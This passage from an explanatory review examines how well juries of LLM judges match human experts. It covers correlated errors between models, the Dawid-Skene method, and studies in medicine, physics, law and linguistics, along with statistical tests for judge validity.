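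The questions are clearly part of the reason. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often one that looked attractive. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. Why so many models choose the same wrong option is a separate question.

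Shared training data is the most commonly suspected cause. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. It offers three possible explanations: the companies train on much of the same internet text, they use human feedback in ways that may reward similar habits, and their models have similar architectures. All three are plausible, but the study didn't test any of them.

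The most direct experimental evidence concerns writing rather than judging. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) showed that models from different makers often converge on similar answers to open-ended requests. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, investigated when in training this begins. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had only learned to predict text and fine-tuned it to write metaphors, without showing it any about time. The resulting model strongly preferred to call time a river. A single training example could strengthen an image the model already favoured, but one example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect. This suggests that some shared habits come from the first stage of training, when models learn from huge collections of text, though it doesn't show that errors in judgment have the same origin.

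The Decider's developers labeled some of its training data with an OpenAI model from the same GPT-5.6 series as one of the LLM judges in the comparison. Nobody has measured how much this contributed to the errors that the Decider and that judge share.

The rubric could also cause shared mistakes. Every judge reads the same rubric, so if the human raters followed a convention it leaves out, every judge may miss it in the same way. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, Jev and all three LLM judges gave lower marks on average than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that unstated conventions, overly literal reading, shared training and a reluctance to give top marks could explain this, but say their data cannot separate these explanations. They propose rerunning the test with the raters' original instructions or with sample essays for each mark. If that closed the gap, a better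 rubric would be an easier remedy than a more varied jury.

### What a mixed jury can still correct

When only one member of a jury makes a mistake, the others can outvote it. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured one such mistake by having four families of models judge each other's answers. After adjusting for answer quality, they found that every family favoured its own answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. In a panel with equal numbers from each family, the other members can offset this bias. Changing the mix of families on the panel altered the outcome of 18.5% of comparisons.

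The method of combining votes matters if a judge malfunctions, for instance by refusing to grade or giving everything the same score. One bad score can shift an average by any amount. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) replaces the average with one that resists extreme values, and shows that it can tolerate faults in up to half of the panel. This protects against judges that fail separately, but not against a fault that affects most of them at once.

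How much a jury seems to help also depends on what it is compared with. Verga and colleagues compared their panel with an average judge, whereas Kohli used the best one. The nine models in Kohli's main test were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the panel's 72.0% was an improvement on choosing a judge at random. A developer without labels doesn't know which judge is best, so a jury is a reasonable hedge.

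Amazon's researchers gained more than that from a large panel. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, each with three different prompts, whether a product description supported claims such as "colour: silver". The 21 judges provided only about 2.6 effective votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. Varying the models helped more than varying the prompts. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. The reference labels somewhat favoured the jury. The researchers accepted 89% of them without human review because the jury's majority matched the label built into the data. An expert then audited 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12, none of them among the 100 on which the judges were unanimous. Finding no errors in 100 is compatible with a true error rate of up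 to about 3%, and those 100 verdicts had also matched the built-in label, a check that Kohli's unanimous verdicts did not have.

Juries do best when models that are wrong can give different wrong answers. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different companies solve problems themselves and took the most common answer. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, this picked a correct solution 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for repeated attempts by one model. All four models gave the same wrong answer on none of the 60 competition problems from 2024 and 2025, on 3.0% of a set of graduate-level science questions, and on 14.3% of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. The equivalent figure for Kohli's panel is 2.9%, or 29 of 1,000 items.

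A pass/fail criterion has only one wrong verdict, so judges who get it wrong always agree with each other. For a typical rubric jury of five judges, each right 80% of the time and with an error correlation of 0.39, Liu's formula implies that all five would be wrong on about 3.7% of criteria and that about 6% of their unanimous verdicts would be mistaken. If their errors were independent, only about 0.1% of unanimous verdicts would be mistaken.

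### Can the votes alone show how accurate the judges are?

Statisticians have tried to do without a reference standard since at least 1979, when Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating observers' error rates from their answers alone. It is a latent-class model, so called because each item's true class is hidden. For pass/fail verdicts, the method starts by treating the majority verdict as correct. It estimates each judge's sensitivity and specificity against these provisional answers, then recalculates the probability that each item deserves to pass, giving more weight to the judges who seem more reliable. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stabilize. *AGORA* (2026) describes the general version for rating scales, which uses a table for each judge showing how often it gives each rating to items of each true class.

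The method can work because accurate judges have a reason to agree: they are all responding to the truth. Let *π* be the share of items that deserve to pass, and *J* a judge's Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one). If the judges err independently once the true verdict is fixed, then for any two of them:

covariance of their votes = *π*(1 − *π*) × *J*₁ × *J*₂

Covariance here measures how much more often the two judges both vote pass than they would by chance. Three judges can produce eight vote patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The unknowns also number seven: *π* and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. As long as the judges do better than chance, the equations have one solution.

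The formula also shows how the method fails. It assumes that the truth is the only reason for judges to vote together, so it treats any bias they share as accuracy. Suppose that half of a set of answers deserve to pass, and that three judges each vote correctly 90% of the time, independently. Now suppose instead that the judges respond to whether an answer sounds confident. Half of the answers do, and each judge passes 90% of those and 10% of the others. Sounding confident goes with deserving to pass, but only 70% of the time. These invented cases produce exactly the same votes:

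| What the judges respond to | Each judge is right | The majority is right | Unanimous verdicts are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quality** | 90% | 97% | 99.9% |
| **Confident tone** | 66% | 69% | 70% |

Given those votes, the Dawid–Skene method would report the figures in the top row in both cases, and adding items would only increase its statistical confidence. Scores based on how evenly a panel divides have the same weakness. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that a unanimous panel scores zero for uncertainty whether it is right or wrong. On Kohli's main dataset, the Dawid–Skene method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a majority vote. On another of the datasets, it beat the majority vote by 0.8 points.

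In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove that, in general, judges' votes alone can't rule out any true pass rate from 0% to 100%. Every rate fits the observed votes perfectly if the votes follow the same pattern on good work as on bad. Assuming that good work gets at least as many pass votes as bad work doesn't help, because the two could still be equal.

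*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that pass/fail verdicts are enough to rank AI systems correctly, given enough data, if the judge does better than chance and makes errors at the same rates on every system's work. With three or more grades, the ranking can be wrong even under these conditions. Equal error rates are also doubtful when judges favour models from their own family or accept mistakes they would make themselves.

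As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose using information about accuracy from outside the votes. Suppose a jury passes 40% of all work, and a separate set of correctly labelled items shows that it passes at least 80% of good work and fails at least 90% of bad work. The share of work that is actually good must then be between 33% and 50%, however strongly the judges' errors are correlated.

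## How closely have LLM juries matched human experts?

People usually supply the correctly labelled items that such a calculation needs, and several research groups have compared LLM judges and juries with human graders directly. Some found that the models matched people better than people matched each other. Others found almost no agreement between models and people. Readers need to know who the humans were, what they graded and which measure the researchers used to interpret these results.

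### MT-Bench and the Panel of LLM Evaluators

The claim that LLM judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other goes back to MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding, and collected answers from six chatbots. They then gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 people on which of two answers was better. The researchers call these voters experts because most were graduate students, and so more skilled than typical crowd workers. Each voter graded at least 20 randomly chosen questions, so voters did not necessarily have expertise in the subjects they graded.

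| | Ties excluded | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 and a human** | 85% | 66% |
| **Two humans** | 81% | 63% |
| **Random guessing** | 50% | 33% |

These figures cover one part of each question. On the other part, GPT-4 and the humans were even closer, at 85% against 82% without ties and 66% against 67% with them. The 85% excludes more than a third of the comparisons, because the person or GPT-4 called a tie or GPT-4 changed its choice when the two answers were swapped.

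Agreement also depended on how much the two chatbots differed in quality, rising from about 70% when they were similar to nearly 100% when one was much better. Any competent judge will therefore score well on a test with many lopsided pairs.

GPT-4 matched people's preferences but often missed mistakes in mathematics. In 20 trials on ten questions, it accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times, although it could solve at least some of the problems when asked separately. Failures fell to three when GPT-4 solved each problem first and was then shown its own solution as a reference.

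Verga and colleagues tested a jury of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, called the Panel of LLM Evaluators, whereas MT-Bench tested single judges. Their human graders were professional annotators at Cohere, which makes Command R, and included novelists, copywriters, editors and journalists. The annotators saw a question, a reference answer and a chatbot's answer, and decided whether the chatbot's answer contained the reference answer, which they could do without knowing the subject.

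The table gives each grader's kappa with the human verdicts on three sets of questions. The text match is a program that only checks whether the reference answer appears in the response.

| Question set | Text match | GPT-4 | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Natural Questions** | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| **TriviaQA** | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| **HotpotQA** | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

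The panel matched human graders more closely than GPT-4 did on all three sets, but it did only about as well as its best member. On two sets of harder questions, the best member was slightly ahead. Verga and colleagues describe the task as "essentially a fuzzy string matching exercise", and on TriviaQA the text match did nearly as well as GPT-4.

GPT-4's poor result was partly due to the prompt. The researchers had chosen the standard prompt because it gave the highest average agreement across all the judges on a small set of human labels. When they told GPT-4 not to overthink the task, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.63 to 0.73. The panel's kappa with that prompt was 0.70, so whether GPT-4 or the panel scored higher depended on the prompt.

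### Can crowd workers stand in for experts?

Some of the best-known evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with 3,000 of these votes, from 2,114 internet addresses. The verdicts matched the votes 87% of the time when ties were excluded and 64% when they were included. Verga and colleagues treated the site's ranking of nine chatbots as correct. The rank correlations they report imply that their panel of LLMs put about four of the 36 pairs in the wrong order and GPT-4 about six.

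Such votes are good evidence of what users prefer but weaker evidence of what is correct, because people often ask chatbots questions they couldn't answer themselves. A voter who asks whether two drugs interact can tell which reply is clearer but may not know which is right.

The bounds for two juries also apply here. If a judge disagrees with crowd workers on 15% of pass/fail verdicts, and the crowd workers disagree with experts on 20%, the judge could disagree with the experts on anywhere from 5% to 35% of them. Crowd votes can support a claim about experts only where someone has shown that the crowd and the experts agree on the same kind of item.

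*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) found signs that LLM judges often don't closely match human graders. Its collection, JUDGE-BENCH (not the same as JudgeBench), combines 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already graded, including translations, summaries, conversations and steps of reasoning. The researchers tested 11 models as single judges and gave them the original human instructions where available.

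GPT-4o, one of the strongest models, agreed with human graders with an average kappa of 0.28 on tasks with categories and an average rank correlation of 0.50 on tasks with graded scales. Its agreement varied widely, with a kappa of 0.84 on a test of which answer follows an instruction better and −0.24, worse than chance, on one set of safety ratings. Refusals to judge sensitive material explain part of the poor results on safety. On most datasets with several human graders, the models agreed with the pooled human judgment less than an individual human did.

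On graded tasks, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, whereas experts apply stricter criteria from their field. They call this speculative. The two groups mostly graded different datasets, so differences between the tasks could also explain the gap. On one set of conversations that both groups rated for safety, GPT-4o agreed about as poorly with experts (kappa of −0.20) as with crowd workers (−0.22).

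Newer models have replaced all the judges in these three studies, so the exact figures are weak evidence of what current models can do. The human labels are still a problem, because even a perfect match with crowd preferences would not show how often specialists would agree with a model.

### A medical jury and its expert panels

The most detailed comparison with specialists comes from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) examined the jury that produced the scores in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*. Panels of two senior internal medicine specialists or two paediatricians reviewed 300 patient records. The two doctors studied each case separately, then met to agree on a diagnosis, their reasoning and a differential diagnosis, which lists the conditions that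 could have explained the patient's state on admission.

Each panel next scored one AI model's diagnosis of the same patient from 1 to 5 on four scales: the diagnosis, the differential diagnosis, the clinical reasoning and patient safety. A safety score of 1 meant a very high risk of harm if doctors treated the patient based on that diagnosis. The panels also scored 30 diagnoses by the hospital's ward doctors, which made 330 in all. A second set of panels later rescored 30 of the AI diagnoses.

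The jury consisted of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and its score was the average of the three models' scores. The table compares both the jury and the second panels with the first panels.

| Scale | Jury's average score was lower by | Rank correlation, jury | Rank correlation, second panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis** | 0.9 points | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| **Differential diagnosis** | 1.3 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
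| **Clinical reasoning** | 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| **Patient safety** | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

Individual jury models gave exactly the same score as the first panel 20% to 32% of the time, while the second panels did so 30% to 37% of the time. The models rarely gave a 5, but they tended to rank the diagnoses in a similar order to the experts. Their rankings were more reliable for whole systems than for single diagnoses. For eight sources of diagnoses ranked by average score, the jury's ranking and the experts' had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.78, on a scale from −1 to 1.

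To correct the offset, Rouillard and colleagues used isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting translation from the jury's scale to the experts' that never turns a higher jury score into a lower expert score. For example, if diagnoses that a judge scored 2 averaged 3.1 from the panels, and those it scored 3 averaged 3.9, the method replaces each 2 with 3.1 and each 3 with 3.9. They fitted a separate translation for each model and scale. To test the translations, they divided the 330 diagnoses into five parts and predicted the expert scores in each part using translations fitted on the other four.

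Calibration removed the average offset and reduced the typical error (root mean squared error) from 1.37 to 1.00 points for the diagnosis and from 1.67 to 1.33 for patient safety. It barely changed the rank correlations because it preserves the order of the scores. It also narrowed the spread of scores. In the companion study, the gap between the best and worst performers shrank from 29% to 13%, because calibration raises low scores but can't raise any score above 5.

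### What the severe-error rates mean

The worst mistake for a hospital is to call a dangerous diagnosis safe. Rouillard and colleagues counted a severe error when the first panel gave a diagnosis a safety score of 1 or 2 and another evaluator scored it at least three points higher. The severe error rate was 4.2% for the LLM jury and 16.7% for the second panels.

The study doesn't give the denominators for these rates, but the percentages leave few possibilities. The jury's rate and those of its three members (5.3%, 7.4% and 3.2%) all fit a total of 95 dangerous diagnoses, which would mean the jury misjudged four. The second panels' 16.7% is probably two out of 12 rather than one out of six, because two out of 12 better fits the researchers' calculation of a 96.3% probability that the jury's true rate is lower than the panels'.

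The comparison is weak because there are so few cases. The 95% interval for the severe error rate is about 2% to 48% for two errors in 12, and about 1% to 10% for four in 95. If the two groups were equally likely to make a severe error, the second panels would still have made at least two of the six errors about 13% of the time.

The definition of a severe error also favours the jury, because a strict grader rarely scores three points above anyone. A grader that gave every diagnosis a 1 would make no severe errors. The jury also benefits from averaging its three models' scores. If the panel's safety score was 2, the jury could make a severe error only if all three models gave a 5, whereas a second panel needed to give only one 5. The published rates are for uncalibrated scores. Calibration raises the jury's scores, so it could also increase the jury's rate of severe errors.

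Averaging did not make the jury safer than its best member, o3, which made three severe errors. In five of the eight cases where at least one model made such an error, a majority of the models made it. Some of the eight may not be the models' fault. In one, the first panel marked a diagnosis as dangerous because it seemed to omit tuberculosis, but the diagnosis did include it. In another, the panel was worried about a stroke in a young patient, and the jury did not have the patient's age.

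### Two limits on the medical result

The jury's prompt included the first panel's diagnosis as the correct one, so the models had to judge how well another diagnosis matched it and what harm a mismatch might do, but didn't have to diagnose the patient themselves. The jury also saw the panel's reasoning according to the main study, but not according to the companion study. Comparing diagnoses is a useful skill, but it still requires two specialists to diagnose every patient first, and the result doesn't show that a jury could judge a diagnosis without them.

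The jury's scores are only as good as the reference. The first panels disagreed with the ward doctors' diagnosis in 137 of the 300 cases, partly because the researchers had picked 161 of the cases where the ward and the AI models strongly disagreed. But if a hospital used its routine records as the reference, the jury would still reward agreement with some diagnoses that specialists reject.

*ROUNDS* (2026), a second medical study, found good agreement on another matching task. GPT-5-mini matched a model's free-text diagnoses to diseases on a list. It chose the same option as two resident physicians on 80.7% of ratings, and the physicians agreed with each other on 84.6% of items. The judge didn't see which option was correct, but it didn't need to, because it only had to recognise different names for the same disease.

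The other limit is that only 30 diagnoses, the ones the second panels rescored, support the claim that the jury agreed with the first panels better than other doctors did. For the diagnosis, the second panels' rank correlation with the first panels was 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.67 that overlaps with the jury's. The jury was still probably closer to the first panels, because on the same 30 diagnoses it had the higher rank correlation in 76% to nearly 100% of random resamples, depending on the scale. Calibration gave the jury a further advantage, because the researchers fitted its scores to the first panels' habits but did not adjust the second panels' scores in the same way.

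### How high agreement can hide missed faults

In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) tested whether language models can check the labels in a minimal-pair benchmark. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, with a label marking which one is supposed to be acceptable. Developers use such pairs to test whether a language model assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability. Some labels are doubtful, so benchmark authors ask native speakers to check them.

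The main English dataset, BLiMP, has 348 pairs with about 20 human judgments each. The judges were crowd workers, but the labels describe what sounds natural to native speakers, so ordinary speakers are a reasonable authority. On 19 pairs (5.5%), no more than half of the judges preferred the sentence that the benchmark labels acceptable. A check should find these pairs, though they aren't necessarily mislabeled, since speakers of different dialects may disagree.

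Tang and Qu gave the same choice to Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna, and also recorded the three models' majority vote. For comparison, they repeatedly drew one, three or five human judges at random for each pair, then scored the models and these human panels against the remaining judges.

| Who checked the pairs | Agreement with the remaining judges | Share of rejected pairs found |
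|---|---|---|
| **One person** | 86.9% | 47% |
| **Three people** | 91.9% | 46% |
| **Five people** | 93.4% | 44% |
| **One model** | 93.7% to 95.3% | 9% to 20% |
| **Majority of three models** | 94.9% | 11% |

Every model did better than five people when measured by agreement, but much worse than one person when measured by the share of rejected pairs found. This happened because faults are rare, so a checker that approved every label would still be right on roughly 94.5% of the pairs. The three-model jury came close to approving everything, objecting to only 1.7% of the pairs.

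An invented example with round numbers shows how this works. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are faulty.

| Checker | Faulty items found | Good items wrongly flagged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Never objects** | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 95% |
| **Rarely objects** | 5 of 50 | 5 of 950 | 95% |
| **Objects more readily** | 25 of 50 | 75 of 950 | 90% |

The last checker finds five times as many faults as the second and has the lowest agreement. Even perfect detection could add only five points to the agreement rate, while each 1% of good items that a checker wrongly flags lowers it by almost a point. Wrong flags also reduced agreement among people in Tang and Qu's study, where only 16% of the pairs that a single judge flagged were also rejected by the remaining judges.

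The models found more faults when the researchers asked them to rate each sentence separately. They caught 38% to 52% of the rejected pairs, but also raised many more false alarms. No model did better than a panel of three people on F1, a measure that combines the share of faults found with the share of flags that are right. This result is uncertain because there were only 19 rejected pairs, and the interval for the difference between the best model and the three-person panel includes zero.

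The contrast was milder in Quebec French, where the judges rejected 112 of 1,693 pairs. Models choosing between the two sentences found 38% to 46% of the rejected pairs, compared with 50% for one person, and their agreement was slightly below that of five people. The English result therefore shows what can happen when faults are rare, but it shouldn't be used to estimate how often models miss faults in general.

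Deleting the pairs that LLM checkers flag would also bias the benchmark. Tang and Qu tested ten smaller language models on both datasets. Among the pairs whose labels people supported, these models scored 18.9 points lower on those flagged by the main LLM checker than on the rest. In one French pair, 92% of the human judges preferred "copinages" to "plugs", but six of the seven LLM checks and most of the tested models chose "plugs". Removing the flagged pairs raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than removing the same number at random. A repeat in Dutch, with the method fixed in advance, found a smaller effect in the same direction. Tang and Qu suggest that the checkers and the tested models share preferences because they were trained on similar text, but they didn't test this explanation.

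### One group of models, several kinds of physics work

The studies so far differ in their models, tasks and human graders, so it is hard to tell which of these accounts for the different results. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) kept the models largely the same and varied the work. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 marked answers to exam questions and textbook problems, as well as essays and scientific plots, and the researchers averaged the models' marks to form a committee. Academics at Durham University who had set the exam questions marked the exam answers, and three to five human markers marked each of the other kinds of work.

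| Work | Amount | Rank correlation between committee and human marks |
|---|---|---|
| **University exam questions, no solution supplied** | 771 answers | 0.70 |
| **School and textbook questions, no solution** | 1,151 answers | 0.85 |
| **The same, with the correct solution** | 1,151 answers | 0.89 |
| **The same, with a false solution** | 1,151 answers | 0.77 |
| **Short essays, no marking guidance** | 55 scripts | 0.09 |
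| **Scientific plots** | 1,400 plots | 0.84 to 0.91 (three models, separately) |

The plots show that good agreement doesn't require a model answer. The models marked them using a short scale that mentioned visible features such as units, labels and sensible axes. Gemini's marks differed from the humans' by 4.2 out of 70 on average, which is within the range of 2.4 to 5.2 for pairs of human markers. The models had some extra help, though, because they saw the student's notebook up to the code for the plot, while the human markers saw only the finished document.

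On the school and textbook questions, the committee's average error was 12.7% of the available marks without a solution and 8.3% with one. Individual human markers averaged 5.1%, but each had contributed to the majority verdict used as the reference. Older OpenAI models wrote all the answers to the exam, school and textbook questions, so the researchers treat these results as the best one could expect with real students.

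Without a solution in the prompt, all five models on the committee gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had given zero. One of these answers, to a question about the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool, left out air pressure. With the correct solution in the prompt, only two such cases remained. But the number of answers that deserved full marks and got zero from all five models rose slightly, from nine to 12. A solution doesn't show every acceptable form of an answer, and the models rejected 9.361 yards, for example, where the solution gave 9.4.

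To test how much the models relied on the reference solutions, Yeadon and colleagues had one of the models introduce errors into them, for instance by changing a sign or making the answer ten times too large. The committee's average error rose to 31.6%, two and a half times its error with no solution. On five longer questions, all five models gave zero to a fully correct answer. The medical jury may have the same weakness, because its prompt also presented a reference as the truth, but Rouillard and colleagues didn't test it with deliberately false diagnoses.

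The essays produced the most misleading numbers. Without guidance, the committee's marks differed from the human average by 13.4 points out of 100. When the researchers added five sample scripts with their marks, the difference fell to 3.2 points, compared with the 6.8 points by which two human markers typically differed. The committee now had a smaller average error than the humans, but its rank correlation with them was 0.03, no better than chance. The sample scripts had taught the models what marks people usually give without helping them tell a good essay from a bad one. The human markers hardly agreed on the order either, with an average correlation of 0.05 between pairs, so this result can't show whether the models are poor judges of essays.

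### What separates the favourable results from the unfavourable ones

The strong and weak results differ most clearly in whether the task gave the judge something definite to check. Models did well when they compared an answer with a reference, matched two names for a disease or looked for the labels on a plot. They did badly on holistic essays and on many of the safety ratings in JUDGE-BENCH. The physics study is the best evidence for this pattern, because largely the same models produced both the strong and the weak results. But the kinds of work in that study also differed in who wrote them and how well the human markers agreed.

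Agreement also depends on how much the work varies in quality, because work that runs from worthless to perfect is easier to rank than work that is all fairly good. A jury that can separate weak systems from strong ones may therefore be unable to tell two strong ones apart. On MT-Bench, agreement fell to about 70% when the two chatbots were of similar quality. The essay marks clustered between about 60 and 72 out of 100, whereas many of the short physics answers earned either full marks or none.

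Using a jury instead of a single judge made surprisingly little difference. The Panel of LLM Evaluators performed as well as its best member, the physics committee matched Claude Opus 4.5 almost exactly on the exam and textbook questions, and the medical jury made one severe error more than o3. This would be expected if a jury's members share most of their errors. The nine judges Kohli tested did, so they provided only about two effective votes.

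Finally, most of the favourable results are rank correlations or overall agreement rates, which can be high even if a judge misses most of the rare cases. Tang and Qu's result looks bad because they also counted the faults that the models missed. On the same data, the agreement rate alone would have suggested that three models could replace five people. Most of the work in the *AsymmetryZero* study scored poorly, so the rare verdict was probably a pass. An expert check of those juries would therefore need to report what share of the work that deserved a pass received one, and to include enough good work to measure this.

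## What if the experts disagree or are wrong?

Experts often give the same work very different marks. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, cites an experiment by Hufeld (2024) in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' law exams. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42% of marks came within one point of the answer's average. An LLM judge that matched one of these graders perfectly would often have given marks far from another's.

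### Three reasons why experts disagree

Two doctors might disagree about whether a medical answer meets a criterion requiring it to warn about a drug's main side effects. One of them may have made an error, such as missing a sentence near the end of the answer. The rubric may be ambiguous, so that one doctor takes "main" to mean the most common side effects and the other the most dangerous. Or they may read both the answer and the criterion the same way but apply different, defensible standards, with one accepting a brief warning and the other also expecting advice on when to seek help.

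When experts make mistakes, checking the work again or adding graders removes many of the errors. When a criterion is ambiguous, adding graders only shows how many people prefer each reading, so someone has to decide what the criterion means. When experts apply different standards, whoever is responsible for the evaluation must choose one or report results under both.

A single agreement figure mixes all three. Discussion can help separate them, since a doctor who overlooked a sentence will usually change the verdict on seeing it, while one with a stricter standard will not. Having experts regrade some items later, without seeing their first verdicts, also helps. Experts who often contradict themselves are probably making errors or finding the criterion unclear.

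### A gap in the rubric

In a study of the Thai bar exam, experts disagreed because of one gap in the marking rules but otherwise agreed. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three examiners and 26 LLM judges mark the same 15 essay answers, five for each of three questions. Every grader received the question, the official marking regulation, a reference answer and the candidate's answer.

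The examiners agreed well on two of the questions, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75. On the third question, their alpha was −0.34, which means they agreed less than they would by chance. Three of the five answers to that question reached the right conclusion without naming the section of the legal code that decides the case. The regulation ranks reasoning from "unusable" to "very good" but doesn't specify how to mark this omission. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 marks out of 10, and the third examiner gave them 1 or 2.

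Twenty-two of the 26 models scored in or near the range set by the majority of examiners, and three fell between that range and the stricter examiner's. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the stricter examiner, though not consistently. This pattern held across companies, model sizes and prices. Three leading models studied more closely had an alpha of 0.77 on all 15 answers, compared with 0.36 for the examiners. The models agreed more than the examiners did, largely because they interpreted an unclear rule the same way.

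The evidence for a minority reading comes from one examiner and three answers, so it can't show how often models miss such readings in general. It also doesn't show which reading is correct, though the Bar Council could settle that by amending the regulation. If it adopted the stricter examiner's reading, almost every model would have been wrong on these answers, and their agreement would not have revealed the error.

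Averaging the examiners' marks would not solve the problem. Marks of 7, 7 and 1.5 average about 5, which none of the three examiners considered right. Choosing the judge that agrees best with the panel would not solve it either, because this favours judges that follow the majority, as Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out. They did not have the examiners practise together beforehand, since that would have hidden the differences they wanted to study. A practice session would be useful for someone building a reference standard, because it would expose the disagreement and force a decision.

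### When the labels themselves are unclear

Low agreement does not always have such a clear cause. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) evaluated AI-generated research questions in astronomy by checking whether later papers had taken them up. For each of 90 questions, graders read abstracts of later papers and labeled the question as answered, partially addressed, posed but still open, or not addressed. The human graders were a non-expert and a professional annotation team.

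| Graders compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| **Non-expert and professional team** | 0.17 |
| **Professional team and each of five models** | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| **Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol** | 0.60 |

The two models in the last row gave the same label to 67 of the 90 questions, but each had a kappa of only 0.21 with the professional team. A developer who checked only whether the two models agreed would have greatly overestimated how well they matched people.

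Mao blames the labels. The graders had definitions, a decision procedure and worked examples, but these still left open how much evidence makes a question "answered". Mao supports this explanation with an experiment that replaced the label names with neutral codes and kept the definitions. GPT-4.1's new labels agreed with its original ones at a kappa of 0.57, compared with more than 0.9 when it repeated the task unchanged, so the model had relied partly on what the names suggested.

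With only two human graders, however, Mao can't rule out that one of them was unreliable. The non-expert marked nine questions as not addressed, and the professional team marked 24. Because one grader was a non-expert, the kappa of 0.17 is also weak evidence of how well two astronomers would agree.

### What human-human agreement can and cannot show

Agreement between experts measures how reproducible their labels are. If two experts rarely agree, neither expert's labels are a good reference standard, and an LLM judge's low agreement with them may not mean the judge is wrong. High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, because experts can make the same mistake, just as models can.

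A judge can score above human-human agreement without being better than an expert, although researchers often treat that agreement as the highest possible score. Suppose three experts and a judge each give the right verdict on 80% of criteria and make errors independently.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| **One expert with another** | 68% |
| **The judge with the majority of the three experts** | 74% |
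| **One of the experts with the same majority** | 84% |

All four graders are equally accurate. The judge's 74% agreement is higher than the experts' 68% only because the judge is compared with the majority verdict of three experts, which is wrong less often than a single expert's. The 84% in the last row is inflated because the expert's own vote counts towards the majority, as the human markers' votes did in the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues.

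Averaged scores have the same effect. If any two graders' scores correlate at 0.50, one grader's scores will correlate at about 0.61 with the average of three others, assuming all are equally noisy. A fair test therefore compares the judge and an expert with the same reference, which must exclude the expert's own vote. The medical jury study did this by comparing its jury and a second set of doctors with the first panels.

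### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. It needs at least three human graders and, in many cases, 50 to 100 items. For pass/fail verdicts, it works as follows:

1. Leave out one expert. For each item, find the share of the remaining experts who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the expert left out.
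2. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as the expert, and how often the expert does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract a margin from the expert's percentage, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for skilled annotators and 10 for crowd workers.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's percentage is significantly higher than the expert's reduced percentage.
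5. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

Suppose the judge matches the remaining experts better than the first expert does on 10 of 100 items, worse on 15, and equally well on 75. The judge then does at least as well as the expert on 85% of items, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 90%. The five-point difference has a standard error of about five points. With a 20-point margin, the difference is (20 − 5) / 5 = 3 standard errors below the margin, so the judge wins. With a 10-point margin, it is only one standard error below, so the judge doesn't win.

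The judge in this example did worse than the expert more often than it did better, so winning means only that a judge is not much worse than one expert at matching the others. In a large enough sample, a judge could do worse than an expert on 25% of items and better on only 6%, and still win under the margin for experts.

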